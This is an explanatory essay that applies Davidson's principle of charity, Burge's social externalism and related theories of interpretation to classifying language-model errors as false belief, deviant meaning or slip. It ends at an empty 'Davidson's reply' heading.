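# Interpretive charity and language model errors: false belief, deviant meaning or performance failure

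## What are the three ways to classify a model's mistake?

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write things that are false. When a person says something false, a listener may conclude that the speaker has the facts wrong, is using a word in an unusual sense, or has misspoken. From the 1970s onwards, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge developed two of the main accounts of how to choose between the first two explanations, and their accounts often lead to different conclusions. Explaining a language model's errors involves a similar choice.

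Take an invented case. A man tells a chatbot that his thigh has ached for a week, deep in the muscle, and asks what is wrong. The model answers that the pain in his thigh muscle is arthritis. On the usual medical definition that cannot be right, whatever else is the matter with him. Unbound Medicine, a publisher of reference works for nurses and doctors, describes arthritis as a disease of joints and contrasts it with rheumatic disease, which may also affect other tissues and organs. (The complaint itself comes from Burge, whose best-known thought experiment features a human patient with it.)

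The model may have a false belief. In that case, it means the same thing by "arthritis" as doctors do, but wrongly believes that the disease can occur in muscle.

The model may instead be using a word with a deviant meaning. Perhaps it uses "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, something like any lasting ache in a joint or muscle. What it means by its sentence could then be true, and a reader would find an error only by taking the word in its ordinary sense.

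The remaining possibility is a performance failure, or slip. The model uses the word "arthritis" as doctors do and has the knowledge that muscles do not get arthritis, but it still gives the wrong answer. This could happen because arthritis of the hip often causes pain in the thigh, so "arthritis" and "thigh" often appear together in medical writing.

Professional health writers already use "arthritis" loosely, so the deviant meaning has some basis in real usage. The CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from the US public health agency, explains that the word literally means joint inflammation but is used in public health as shorthand for more than 100 rheumatic conditions. Some of these affect the tissues around the joints. The survey question the CDC uses to count working-age adults with arthritis also names gout, lupus and fibromyalgia. The main symptom of fibromyalgia is widespread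 pain in muscles and other soft tissue. A model that learned the word from such material could have picked up a use in which some muscle pain counts as arthritis, though even this wider use would not cover a pulled muscle.

### Why the output alone cannot decide

Suppose the model accepts its own sentence as true. Its acceptance depends on both what the sentence means in the model's use and what the model believes about thighs and diseases. An interpreter who gives "arthritis" its medical meaning has to attribute a false belief to the model, but one who widens the meaning to include muscle ailments can attribute a true belief. Both interpretations fit the same sentence because the change in assigned meaning offsets the change in assigned belief.

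Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called a speaker's holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", which are what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knows only that the speaker holds the sentence true cannot tell how much each contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the difficulty as a circle, because an interpreter must know what the speaker believes to assign meanings to the speaker's words, and must know what the words mean to identify the beliefs.

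In Davidson's example, you and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in the position of the smaller one. Your friend may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands and so believe something false about the boat. But if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that your friend uses "yawl" differently from you and isn't mistaken about the boat. Choosing between these explanations requires information about the speaker's circumstances that the remark doesn't contain.

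A follow-up question helps only if the two readings predict different answers to it. Suppose the man with the sore thigh asks whether arthritis affects the joints, and the model says yes. That doesn't show that the model uses "arthritis" in the ordinary sense, because a speaker who also used the word for ailments outside the joints would give the same answer.

The sailing example leaves out slips, which are outputs that the speaker would not stand by. Davidson starts from sentences that the speaker holds true, so a slip should not count as evidence. An interpreter who counts it will look for an odd belief or an odd meaning to explain it. With a language model, the interpreter has to work out whether an output reflects anything the model accepts, as well as what the model believes and what its words mean.

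### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a model takes the text so far (the context) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program adds one token to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numerical settings of its internal connections. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while the context changes with every message.

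Chatbots usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. If the model gives "a strain" a probability of 60 percent and "arthritis" 30 percent, about three in ten users would be told they have arthritis, and they couldn't tell from that one reply that the model usually gives a different answer.

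Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights over trillions of words from websites, books and other sources so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations, and then on answers that people have ranked, so that it favors helpful, honest and harmless replies. A mistake about arthritis can originate in either stage. The model may have learned a falsehood, or a loose use of the word "arthritis", from the pretraining text. It may also have learned in post-training to give a definite diagnosis where a doctor would hesitate.

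Many recent models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. Millière and Buckner advise caution about treating these steps as a record of what the model believes, so reading them may not settle the arthritis case. They cite evidence that the content and logic of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

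Looking at the model's internal activity does not solve the problem by itself either. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose brain enters a certain state when it sees a fly and sometimes when it sees a bee. One could call this state a fly detector that sometimes errs or a fly-or-bee detector that never does. A state inside a language model that responds to both joint disease and sore muscles would raise the same choice between false belief and deviant meaning. Millière and Buckner explain that the usual solution appeals to function, so that a state misrepresents when it is triggered by something it does not have the function of detecting. An interpreter then has to explain what gave the state its function, and for a language model the obvious candidate is its training history.

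Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what comes out on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner note that a failed performance need not show that the competence is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight answers to every question. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without intermediate reasoning, they failed to reliably produce about a quarter to a third of the facts in response to ordinary questions. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but be unable to name the band that first played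 at that club. The measure is generous, since a single passage that brings out the fact is enough, but the results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance.

### Sentences, assertions and beliefs

A model can produce a false sentence without making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits the logician Gottlob Frege with distinguishing between a thought, judging that thought to be true, and asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Similarly, a model makes no error if it writes the sentence about the thigh in a comic scene about an incompetent doctor. The same sentence may be an error when the model gives it as the answer to the man's question.

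Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is an assertion in the full sense. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model fresh from pretraining fails the first condition, and that a model with further training for correctness may pass the first but fails the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, look at how the capacity for assertion develops and propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", for what chatbots do. This dispute matters little for classifying errors, because an answer can be false and can mislead a patient whether or not it is a full assertion.

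The false-belief reading of the thigh case requires that the model have beliefs. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, holds that models produce falsehoods without beliefs or communicative goals, and points out that they generate language by predicting the next word. Pretraining does reward models for predicting tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all a trained model does. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". A model may acquire other capacities while being trained to predict tokens, so next-word prediction doesn't rule out the false-belief reading, though that reading still needs an argument in its favor.

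### What counts as a hallucination

Engineers call many of these errors hallucinations, a word whose meaning has changed with the technology. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation research, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chatbots, it came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

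Two standards of judgment from this history are still in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with what the user supplied. If the man pastes in a doctor's letter that diagnoses a muscle strain and the model summarizes it as a diagnosis of arthritis, the summary is unfaithful. If the letter itself reports arthritis of the thigh muscle and the model repeats this, the summary is faithful, even though the claim is false.

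Neither label identifies a cause. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) rightly objects that the usual split conflates the source of an error with the standard used to judge it. A model can contradict the doctor's letter because it misread a word or because of a belief about thigh pain it acquired in training. Researchers also disagree about whether errors by both standards should be called hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the view that only a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use is a hallucination, and that truth about the world is a separate matter.

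Liu and colleagues try to unify the rival definitions in one scheme. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which might be a document, a database or the real world, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then lists the output's claims, and the output contains a hallucination if any of them is false in the reference world. The scheme explains some stubborn disagreements. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

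When listing the model's claims in the thigh case, the evaluator must decide what "arthritis" meant before checking whether the claims are true. In practice evaluators assume the ordinary meaning, so they record a deviant meaning as a factual error. Slips cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model knows it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal test cannot exclude those cases, because it checks only whether a claim is false. For sorting errors, it is better to define a hallucination as a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause.

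### Why the class matters

The three kinds of mistake need different repairs and give different reasons to expect a right or wrong answer next time. If the model believes that muscles get arthritis, it should repeat the claim when asked in other words, and it may recommend a treatment meant for joints. Someone has to correct the belief, through further training or by putting the right fact in the context. If the model only uses the word "arthritis" too broadly, its advice about the muscle may be sound, and agreeing on a definition will fix the problem. If it slipped, it may well answer correctly on a second attempt, and teaching it the definition of arthritis won't help because it already has it. Calderon and colleagues draw a related distinction between facts that a model lacks, where it can only guess, and facts that it stores but cannot reach. An accuracy score doesn't separate the two,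 but missing facts require more or better pretraining, while unreachable ones require post-training or time to reason. In their tests, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not produce directly. A repair that works on only some errors can also help tell them apart. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying the first token of the right answer rescued about 60 percent of the failures that reasoning also rescued, against 27 to 34 percent of the rest.

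## How does the principle of charity divide error between belief and meaning?

The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should read a speaker who seems to be wrong as largely right and rational, even if that means giving some of the speaker's words an unusual meaning. The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle in 1959 while asking how to find out whom a speaker refers to by a name.

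Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes just five statements about "Caesar". One mentions the ablative absolute, a construction in Latin grammar, and another mentions Boadicea, the queen who led a revolt against the Romans in Britain about a century after Julius Caesar's death. The table compares two people Charles could be talking about, Julius Caesar and Boadicea's actual husband, Prasutagus.

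| Charles's statement | If "Caesar" is Julius Caesar | If "Caesar" is Prasutagus |
|---|---|---|
| "Caesar conquered Gaul" | True | False |
| "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" | True | False |
| "Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March" | True | False |
| "Caesar was addicted to the use of the ablative absolute" | True | False |
| "Caesar was married to Boadicea" | False | True |
| Number true | 4 | 1 |

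Wilson's rule is to take a name as referring to whoever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. By this rule, Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and has one false belief, about the marriage. If "Caesar" referred to Prasutagus, Charles would have four false beliefs about a British king.

Counting works here because Charles makes only five statements. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, points out that it stops working once the interpreter includes everything a speaker is committed to. Someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. Jackman therefore gives more weight to the commitments a speaker holds more firmly. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of them was false. On this view,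 Charles could be talking about Prasutagus if he would give up the other four statements before the one about the marriage.

W. V. Quine took up Wilson's principle in *Word and Object* (1960), a book about translation. His maxim was that assertions "startlingly false on the face of them" probably conceal a difference of language, because beyond a certain point a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Jackman quotes some simple applications that Quine gave later. If people refuse to accept a sentence while standing in the rain, a translator has reason not to render it as "It is raining." If they accept a compound sentence but reject one of its parts, the translator shouldn't read the joining word as "and".

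Quine saw no difference in principle between interpreting foreigners and interpreting neighbors. We normally take a neighbor's words to mean what they would mean if we said them. But in a passage that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes, Quine allows us to drop that assumption when doing so makes the neighbor's message less absurd.

The maxim helps only a little with the chatbot that diagnosed arthritis in a thigh muscle. Confusion about which tissues a disease affects is common, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden meaning. If the model had written that arthritis flows through Paris, it would be much more plausible that it was using the word differently.

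Jackman stresses that Quine's maxim and Wilson's rule have different purposes. Quine's maxim is a guide to what is likely, so it can sometimes fail. Wilson meant his rule as part of an account of what makes a name refer to one person rather than another, so a single clear case in which it gives the wrong referent counts against it.

### Davidson's procedure

Davidson held that we cannot understand anyone without charity. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson as asking what you would have to know to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming from the start what the words mean. To answer these questions, Davidson describes radical interpretation, in which the interpreter begins with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs.

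The evidence consists of sentences that the speaker holds true, together with the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. An interpreter can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before knowing what it means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example of Quine's. A speaker of an unknown language accepts "Gavagai!" at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit is in view. After many observations of this kind, the interpreter draws a general conclusion:

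*Speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.*

That describes what the speakers accept. To say what the sentence means, the interpreter needs a statement about when it is true:

*"Gavagai!" is true when, and only when, the person saying it can see a rabbit.*

The observations don't justify this step by themselves, since the speakers might all be wrong about rabbits. The interpreter has to rely on charity, which here is the assumption that the speakers can generally tell whether there is a rabbit in front of them.

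A language has no longest sentence, so the interpreter cannot work through the sentences one at a time. Davidson's interpreter looks for a theory with a limited number of axioms that states, for every sentence, the conditions under which it is true. He took the form of the theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. For German, one axiom links the word "Schnee" to snow, and another states that "ist weiss" applies to whatever is white. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson takes truth for granted and uses it to explain meaning, reversing Tarski's approach of assuming translation to define truth.

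A theory could get the truth of a sentence right and its meaning wrong. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. Davidson answers that the theory has to work for the whole language. An interpreter who took "Schnee" to mean grass would have to treat a German speaker as mistaken for pointing at snow and saying, "Das ist Schnee."

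In later work, Davidson separated charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together logically. Without this assumption, the interpreter could not work out which words mean "and", "not" and "if". Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in the speaker's place, and is mostly right about them.

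The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that correspondence applies most strongly to what is in plain view. The further a belief is from what the speaker can see, the more ways she can be reasonably mistaken. An interpreter should therefore suspect the translation if a speaker seems to be wrong about whether there is a rabbit at her feet, but a false belief is a good explanation if she seems to be wrong about how long rabbits live.

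The interpreter assigns beliefs and meanings together and revises both as the speaker accepts more sentences. Davidson wants the interpreter to attribute true beliefs to the speaker as far as possible, but he allows some false ones when they make the theory simpler. He also accepts that several finished theories may fit the evidence equally well.

### Why a mistake needs a background of true beliefs

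Davidson argues that nobody could identify people who are wrong about nearly everything, so charity can't be faulted for leading interpreters to overlook them. Until an interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with sentences of her own, he writes, "there are no mistakes to make".

Ludwig's argument in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* depends on what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. His example is someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would attribute that belief only to someone who also believed that guns fire bullets and have barrels, that drawers open and have space inside them, that the desk is bigger than its drawer, and so on. If the drawer is empty, the belief is false. But suppose we take away the other beliefs one by one, until the person thinks guns are alive, have no barrels and grow in fields. At some point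 we no longer have any reason to say that the belief is about a gun, and so no reason to call it a false belief about a gun. Ludwig says errors in reasoning work similarly. An interpreter recognizes a thought as irrational because it departs from a pattern that otherwise makes sense.

On this argument, an interpreter can attribute a false belief to a speaker only if the speaker is right about a good deal in the same area. If the chatbot associates arthritis with stiff joints, worn cartilage and old age, and is wrong only about whether it affects muscles, an interpreter can reasonably conclude that it has a false belief about arthritis. If it were wrong about all of these things, the interpreter would have little reason to think that its word "arthritis" meant arthritis. The argument doesn't show that any particular belief is true, or specify how much error is too much.

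Davidson's friend who calls a ketch a yawl meets this condition, since he plainly knows about boats. In fog, he could easily have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, which stands in front of the rudder on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. On a clear day, an interpreter who attributed that false belief to him would have to explain how he missed something so obvious. No such explanation is needed if the interpreter takes him to mean something different by "yawl".

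Although the friend gives the word a different meaning, he is probably still wrong about what other sailors call the boat. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson admits to the same kind of mistake, having thought that "malaprop" could not be used as a common noun for a misused word. He calls such errors about dictionary usage philosophically uninteresting, because a speaker who makes them can still be understood.

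### Malapropisms and meanings for one occasion

Davidson's essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" takes its title from a line by Mrs Malaprop, a character in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and audiences easily understand her.

Davidson explains their success with two theories a hearer has of a speaker's words. The prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker before the remark. On a typical prior theory, "epitaphs" means inscriptions on tombs. Mrs Malaprop's remark would then be absurd, so the hearer realizes that something is wrong, and the similar sound of "epithets" suggests what she had in mind. The hearer then forms a passing theory, which is how he actually interprets the remark. The passing theory has to give "epitaph" the whole role that "epithet" has for other people, including its logical connections to other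 words. Speaker and hearer can start with different prior theories and still communicate, as long as they arrive at the same passing theory.

Davidson holds that "epitaphs" literally means epithets when Mrs Malaprop says it, even if she says it only once. Philosophers who think that convention fixes meaning would accept that *she* means epithets but deny that her words do. Because Davidson emphasizes the individual speaker, he also disagrees with Burge, who holds that the community's usage helps determine what a speaker means.

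Even so, Davidson thinks a speaker can give a word a new meaning only if the speaker expects the audience to have enough clues to find it. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice "There's glory for you" and claims to mean "There's a nice knockdown argument for you." In Davidson's view, Humpty Dumpty fails to mean this, because he knows Alice cannot work it out. The philosopher Keith Donnellan later discussed this scene in a reply to a critic, and remarked that he could end the reply with "There's glory for you." His readers would have understood him, because he had given them the background.

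This account treats some slips in the same way as unusual meanings. Davidson mentions that a speaker may use the wrong word "through ignorance, inadvertence, or design". Someone who knows the word "epithet" may say "epitaph" in a hurry, and the hearer will make the same adjustment as for Mrs Malaprop. But the hearer should add Mrs Malaprop's odd use to the prior theory for their next conversation, and should disregard the hurried speaker's slip. A hearer can work out what a speaker meant from one remark without being able to tell whether the speaker slipped or uses the word unusually.

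### Rival rules for attributing errors

A speaker in a bad position to learn the truth will probably have some false beliefs, and an interpreter who tries to avoid attributing them will misread the speaker. Grandy, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), proposed a principle of humanity instead of charity, under which interpreters attribute to the speaker the beliefs and desires they would expect to have themselves in the speaker's circumstances.

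Suppose a child learns about animals from a picture book that groups whales with fish, and then says that whales are fish. An interpreter who wanted to attribute only true beliefs to the child could take "fish" to mean anything with fins that lives in the sea. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity would say that the child has a false belief, because almost anyone who learned from that book would have it too.

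Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, built a similar allowance into a larger set of rules. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, inside and out, and who wants to determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
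- Truthfulness: Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the people he talks to to do the same.
- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it.
- The triangle principle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

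Lewis's version of charity requires that a single method of learning from experience could lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's beliefs. Karl may therefore hold false beliefs if his evidence was misleading. Lewis anticipates the objection that interpreters are relying on their own opinion of what Karl ought to believe. He agrees that they are, and asks whether they should instead rely on "an opinion we don't hold".

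Lewis also thinks that Davidson relies too heavily on what people say. He would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, treating Karl's speech as one more kind of behavior. He would work out what Karl's words mean only after that. For example, if the friend on the shore sketched the passing boat, the sketch could show where he thought the smaller mast was before anyone decided what he meant by "yawl".

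Another alternative, proposed by Timothy Williamson, is for interpreters to maximize the speaker's knowledge. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn, 2012) describes the example Williamson uses to support this. Emanuel wrongly believes that he can read people's characters and life histories in their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and makes a long series of judgments, such as "She is F" and "She is G". All of them are false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of. He also judges, correctly, "She is standing in front of me."

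Say that Emanuel makes ten judgments about character and history. If "she" refers to Elsie, ten of his eleven beliefs are true, but if it refers to Celia, only one is. An interpreter who counted true beliefs would have to choose Elsie, which is absurd. Under Williamson's rule, "she" refers to Celia, because Emanuel can see that Celia is in front of him and so knows it, whereas his ten beliefs, if they were about Elsie, would only be lucky guesses. The principle of humanity gives the same answer, because someone who looked at Celia with too much faith in face-reading would form false beliefs about her and would have no way of forming beliefs about Elsie. Lewis's version of charity also supports this answer, since none of Emanuel's evidence concerns Elsie.

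McGlynn then changes the case so that Emanuel is looking at a reflection of Celia in a mirror. "She is standing in front of me" is now false, and Emanuel makes no other judgment about what he sees. Whichever woman "she" refers to, none of his beliefs is knowledge, so Williamson's rule does not determine which woman it is. In this version, the three rules give three different results.

| What the interpreter aims for | Emanuel sees Celia directly | Emanuel sees Celia's reflection |
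|---|---|---|
| The most true beliefs | Elsie | Elsie |
| The most knowledge | Celia | Neither |
| The errors a person in his place would make | Celia | Celia |

McGlynn thinks that Emanuel is still talking about Celia and that the causal link between them explains why. His other main example is Jane, a drug trial participant who seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane happens to look at Helen and correctly judges "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes." Jane knows that she is hallucinating and could easily have picked one of the imaginary figures, so McGlynn argues that these beliefs are not knowledge, even though they are about Helen. Williamson could reply that the link to Helen would give Jane knowledge in more normal circumstances. McGlynn has no counterexample to that weaker claim, but he thinks it is too weak to show much of a connection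 between reference and knowledge.

McGlynn also mentions that all of these examples, including Williamson's, test a rule on a single use of "she", while a real interpreter would look for an account of the word that fits many uses. An interpreter who had heard Emanuel say "she" of hundreds of women he was looking at would hardly make an exception for Elsie, even to give him ten more true beliefs. The crude count of true beliefs therefore works worst when an interpreter applies it to a single remark.

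### Does charity make people too right?

Jackman describes many critics who think that ordinary life refutes the principle of charity. Alvin Goldman, for example, argues that we often readily attribute false or even inconsistent beliefs to people. If interpreters had to treat speakers as right wherever they could, they would have to explain away mistakes that everyone recognizes.

Jackman gives the example of a man who feels water drip onto his head from an air conditioner and says that it is raining. An interpreter could make the remark true by taking "rain" to include water from air conditioners, but that is plainly not what the man means. Jackman answers that charity applies to a person's whole language and gives more weight to firmly held commitments. The man is presumably also committed to the view that rain falls from clouds. If he looked up and saw the air conditioner, he would take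 back his remark and keep his view about clouds, so an interpreter who weighs his commitments will count the remark as false.

Davidson says his method "is not designed to eliminate disagreement". He asks interpreters to treat speakers as right as far as possible, subject to common-sense and scientific knowledge of "explicable error", or mistakes with an understandable cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his talk of maximizing agreement misleading because it obscures this qualification. An interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever the speaker's history and situation make that the more reasonable choice. On this reading, one bizarre error can count against an interpretation more than several ordinary ones.

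A well-known psychology experiment, described by Ludwig, illustrates this. Participants see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that if a card's letter is a vowel, its number is odd. The right cards are E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people turn over E and 5 instead.

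Some psychologists have taken results like this as evidence that people are irrational. Ludwig suggests that many participants understood the rule differently from the experimenters. When a card shark says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace," listeners assume that all aces have the mark. Participants who understood the experimenters' rule in the same way would think that every odd number must have a vowel behind it, so they would have good reason to check the 5. This reading can't be the whole explanation, because it would require them to turn over all four cards. Ludwig suggests that they neglected the 4 through inattention, and notes that people understand the mistake when someone explains it. His account combines a difference in meaning with a performance failure, without attributing a false belief about logic to anyone.

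The appeal to explicable error answers the critics, but it means that charity can sort errors only if the interpreter also knows what kinds of mistake a given speaker is likely to make. With people, much of this is common knowledge. We know that fog hides masts, that children believe their picture books and that attention wanders. We have no comparable experience with chatbots. It would be bizarre for a doctor to say that a patient had arthritis in a thigh muscle, and a colleague might well suspect an unusual use of the word. The same answer is less surprising from a program trained on many paragraphs that contain both "arthritis" and "thigh".

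## Why does Burge hold that the arthritis patient still means arthritis?

Burge holds that what a person means can depend on how other people use a word, even when the person has got part of that usage wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this view social externalism. On this view, the contents of our attitudes (what we believe, intend or fear) depend on the norms of the society around us. An interpreter who accepts this view has a reason to give a speaker's words their ordinary meaning and conclude that the speaker is mistaken.

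### The three steps

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years. The patient believes, correctly, that his arthritis is more painful in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that there are several kinds of arthritis, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also comes to fear that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor, she replies that it can't have, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

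Burge next imagines the same patient in a different community. From birth, his body goes through the same physical events. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. In both situations he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nothing he heard encouraged him to apply it to a thigh or discouraged him from doing so. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments as well as for arthritis. Their ordinary usage includes the patient's application of the word to his thigh, which was a mistake in the first situation.

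Burge's last step is to interpret this second situation. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, since it applies to ailments outside the joints, and the patient has no other word that means arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes he has some other, wider condition, which philosophers often call "tharthritis".

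| | Actual community | Imagined community |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's body, experiences and words | The same | The same |
| What "arthritis" applies to | Inflammations of the joints | Those and various other rheumatoid ailments |
| What the patient believes | He has arthritis in his thigh | He has tharthritis in his thigh |
| Whether the belief is true | False | True |

Nothing inside the patient differs between the two columns, so Burge concludes that the difference in belief comes from the community. He remarks that the patient could have dropped dead right after first telling the doctor of his fear, before the doctor could correct him. The patient's belief therefore doesn't depend on the correction, although the correction is good evidence of what he believed.

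### Why take the patient at his word?

In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt points out that Burge's imagined community is relevant only if the patient in the first situation really believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. If the patient instead had a private notion, he could have the same notion in both communities, and there would be no difference in his beliefs to explain.

Burge holds that the patient still means arthritis because the man is rational, intelligent and generally competent in English, and nearly everything else he says about arthritis is true. A listener who gave his word "arthritis" a special meaning would also have to reinterpret all his ordinary remarks about arthritis in his wrists and ankles.

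The patient's response to the doctor is also evidence that he means arthritis. If he had meant tharthritis all along, the doctor would only have corrected his choice of word, and he could have kept his belief about his thigh and reworded it. Instead he gives up the belief. Burge observes that people in this position usually use a dictionary to check their beliefs as well as their wording, and don't protest that everyone has misunderstood them.

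Czarnecki, in *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood*, describes a rival reading of this conversation. On that reading, none of the patient's earlier beliefs were about arthritis, not even the true one about his knees, and the correction changed his understanding of the word so much that he acquired a new concept. This is consistent with everything the patient says to the doctor. But he would probably say afterwards that he has had arthritis in his knees for years and used to think it could reach his thigh, and if the rival reading were right, he would be misreporting his own past.

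Burge's remaining evidence is the way we report beliefs. The patient's wife might tell a friend, "He thought he had arthritis in his thigh," and she could still say so after hearing what the doctor said. Pitt quotes Burge's rule that "literal interpretation is *ceteris paribus* preferred", where *ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal". If the wife's report is literally true, the patient has a belief about arthritis, despite his mistake about where it can occur.

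The patient therefore has what Burge calls an incomplete understanding. He has the concept of arthritis and uses it in his thinking, but is wrong about part of what it covers. Burge's 1979 article describes this possibility as the key to the thought experiment.

One might object that a rational man couldn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh. If "arthritis" means "inflammation of the joints", the patient seems to believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in a part of his thigh that has no joints. Burge replies that a person can believe one of these things without believing the other. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that Burge had argued a year before the arthritis article that someone can coherently doubt whether two synonymous expressions are synonymous. A competent speaker might wonder whether every attorney is a lawyer, for instance, without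 wondering whether every lawyer is a lawyer. Frances (2016) examines a family of arguments that use premises about concepts and rationality against externalism, and concludes that they are flawed in many ways and can't be repaired.

### Where Burge would reinterpret the speaker

Burge doesn't think we must always give a person's words their public meaning. His example is a speaker who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a kind of fruit drink. Burge agrees that if this man says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, it would be misleading to report that he believes he has been drinking apes. It is natural to take his word "orangutan" to mean the drink.

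The arthritis patient knows a good deal about arthritis and applies the word correctly to his own joints, whereas the man at breakfast uses "orangutan" for something he wants passed across the table and has no beliefs about apes that he would express with the word. Wikforss, who otherwise opposes Burge, says in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors* that such a speaker does not understand the concept of an orangutan at all, rather than understanding it incompletely.

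Burge also exempts slips of the tongue from literal interpretation. A speaker who swaps two sounds or says the wrong word in a hurry will usually correct himself when someone repeats his words. The arthritis patient wouldn't correct himself if the doctor repeated his sentence, because it is what he meant to say.

Burge gives no formula for how much a speaker must know before we should stop reinterpreting him. A man who thought arthritis was a disease of the joints, the thighs and the liver would be harder to classify than the original patient, and a man who thought it was a kind of rash would be harder still. Whether a speaker incompletely understands a word is therefore clear enough at the ends of the range and vague in between.

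### Davidson's reply

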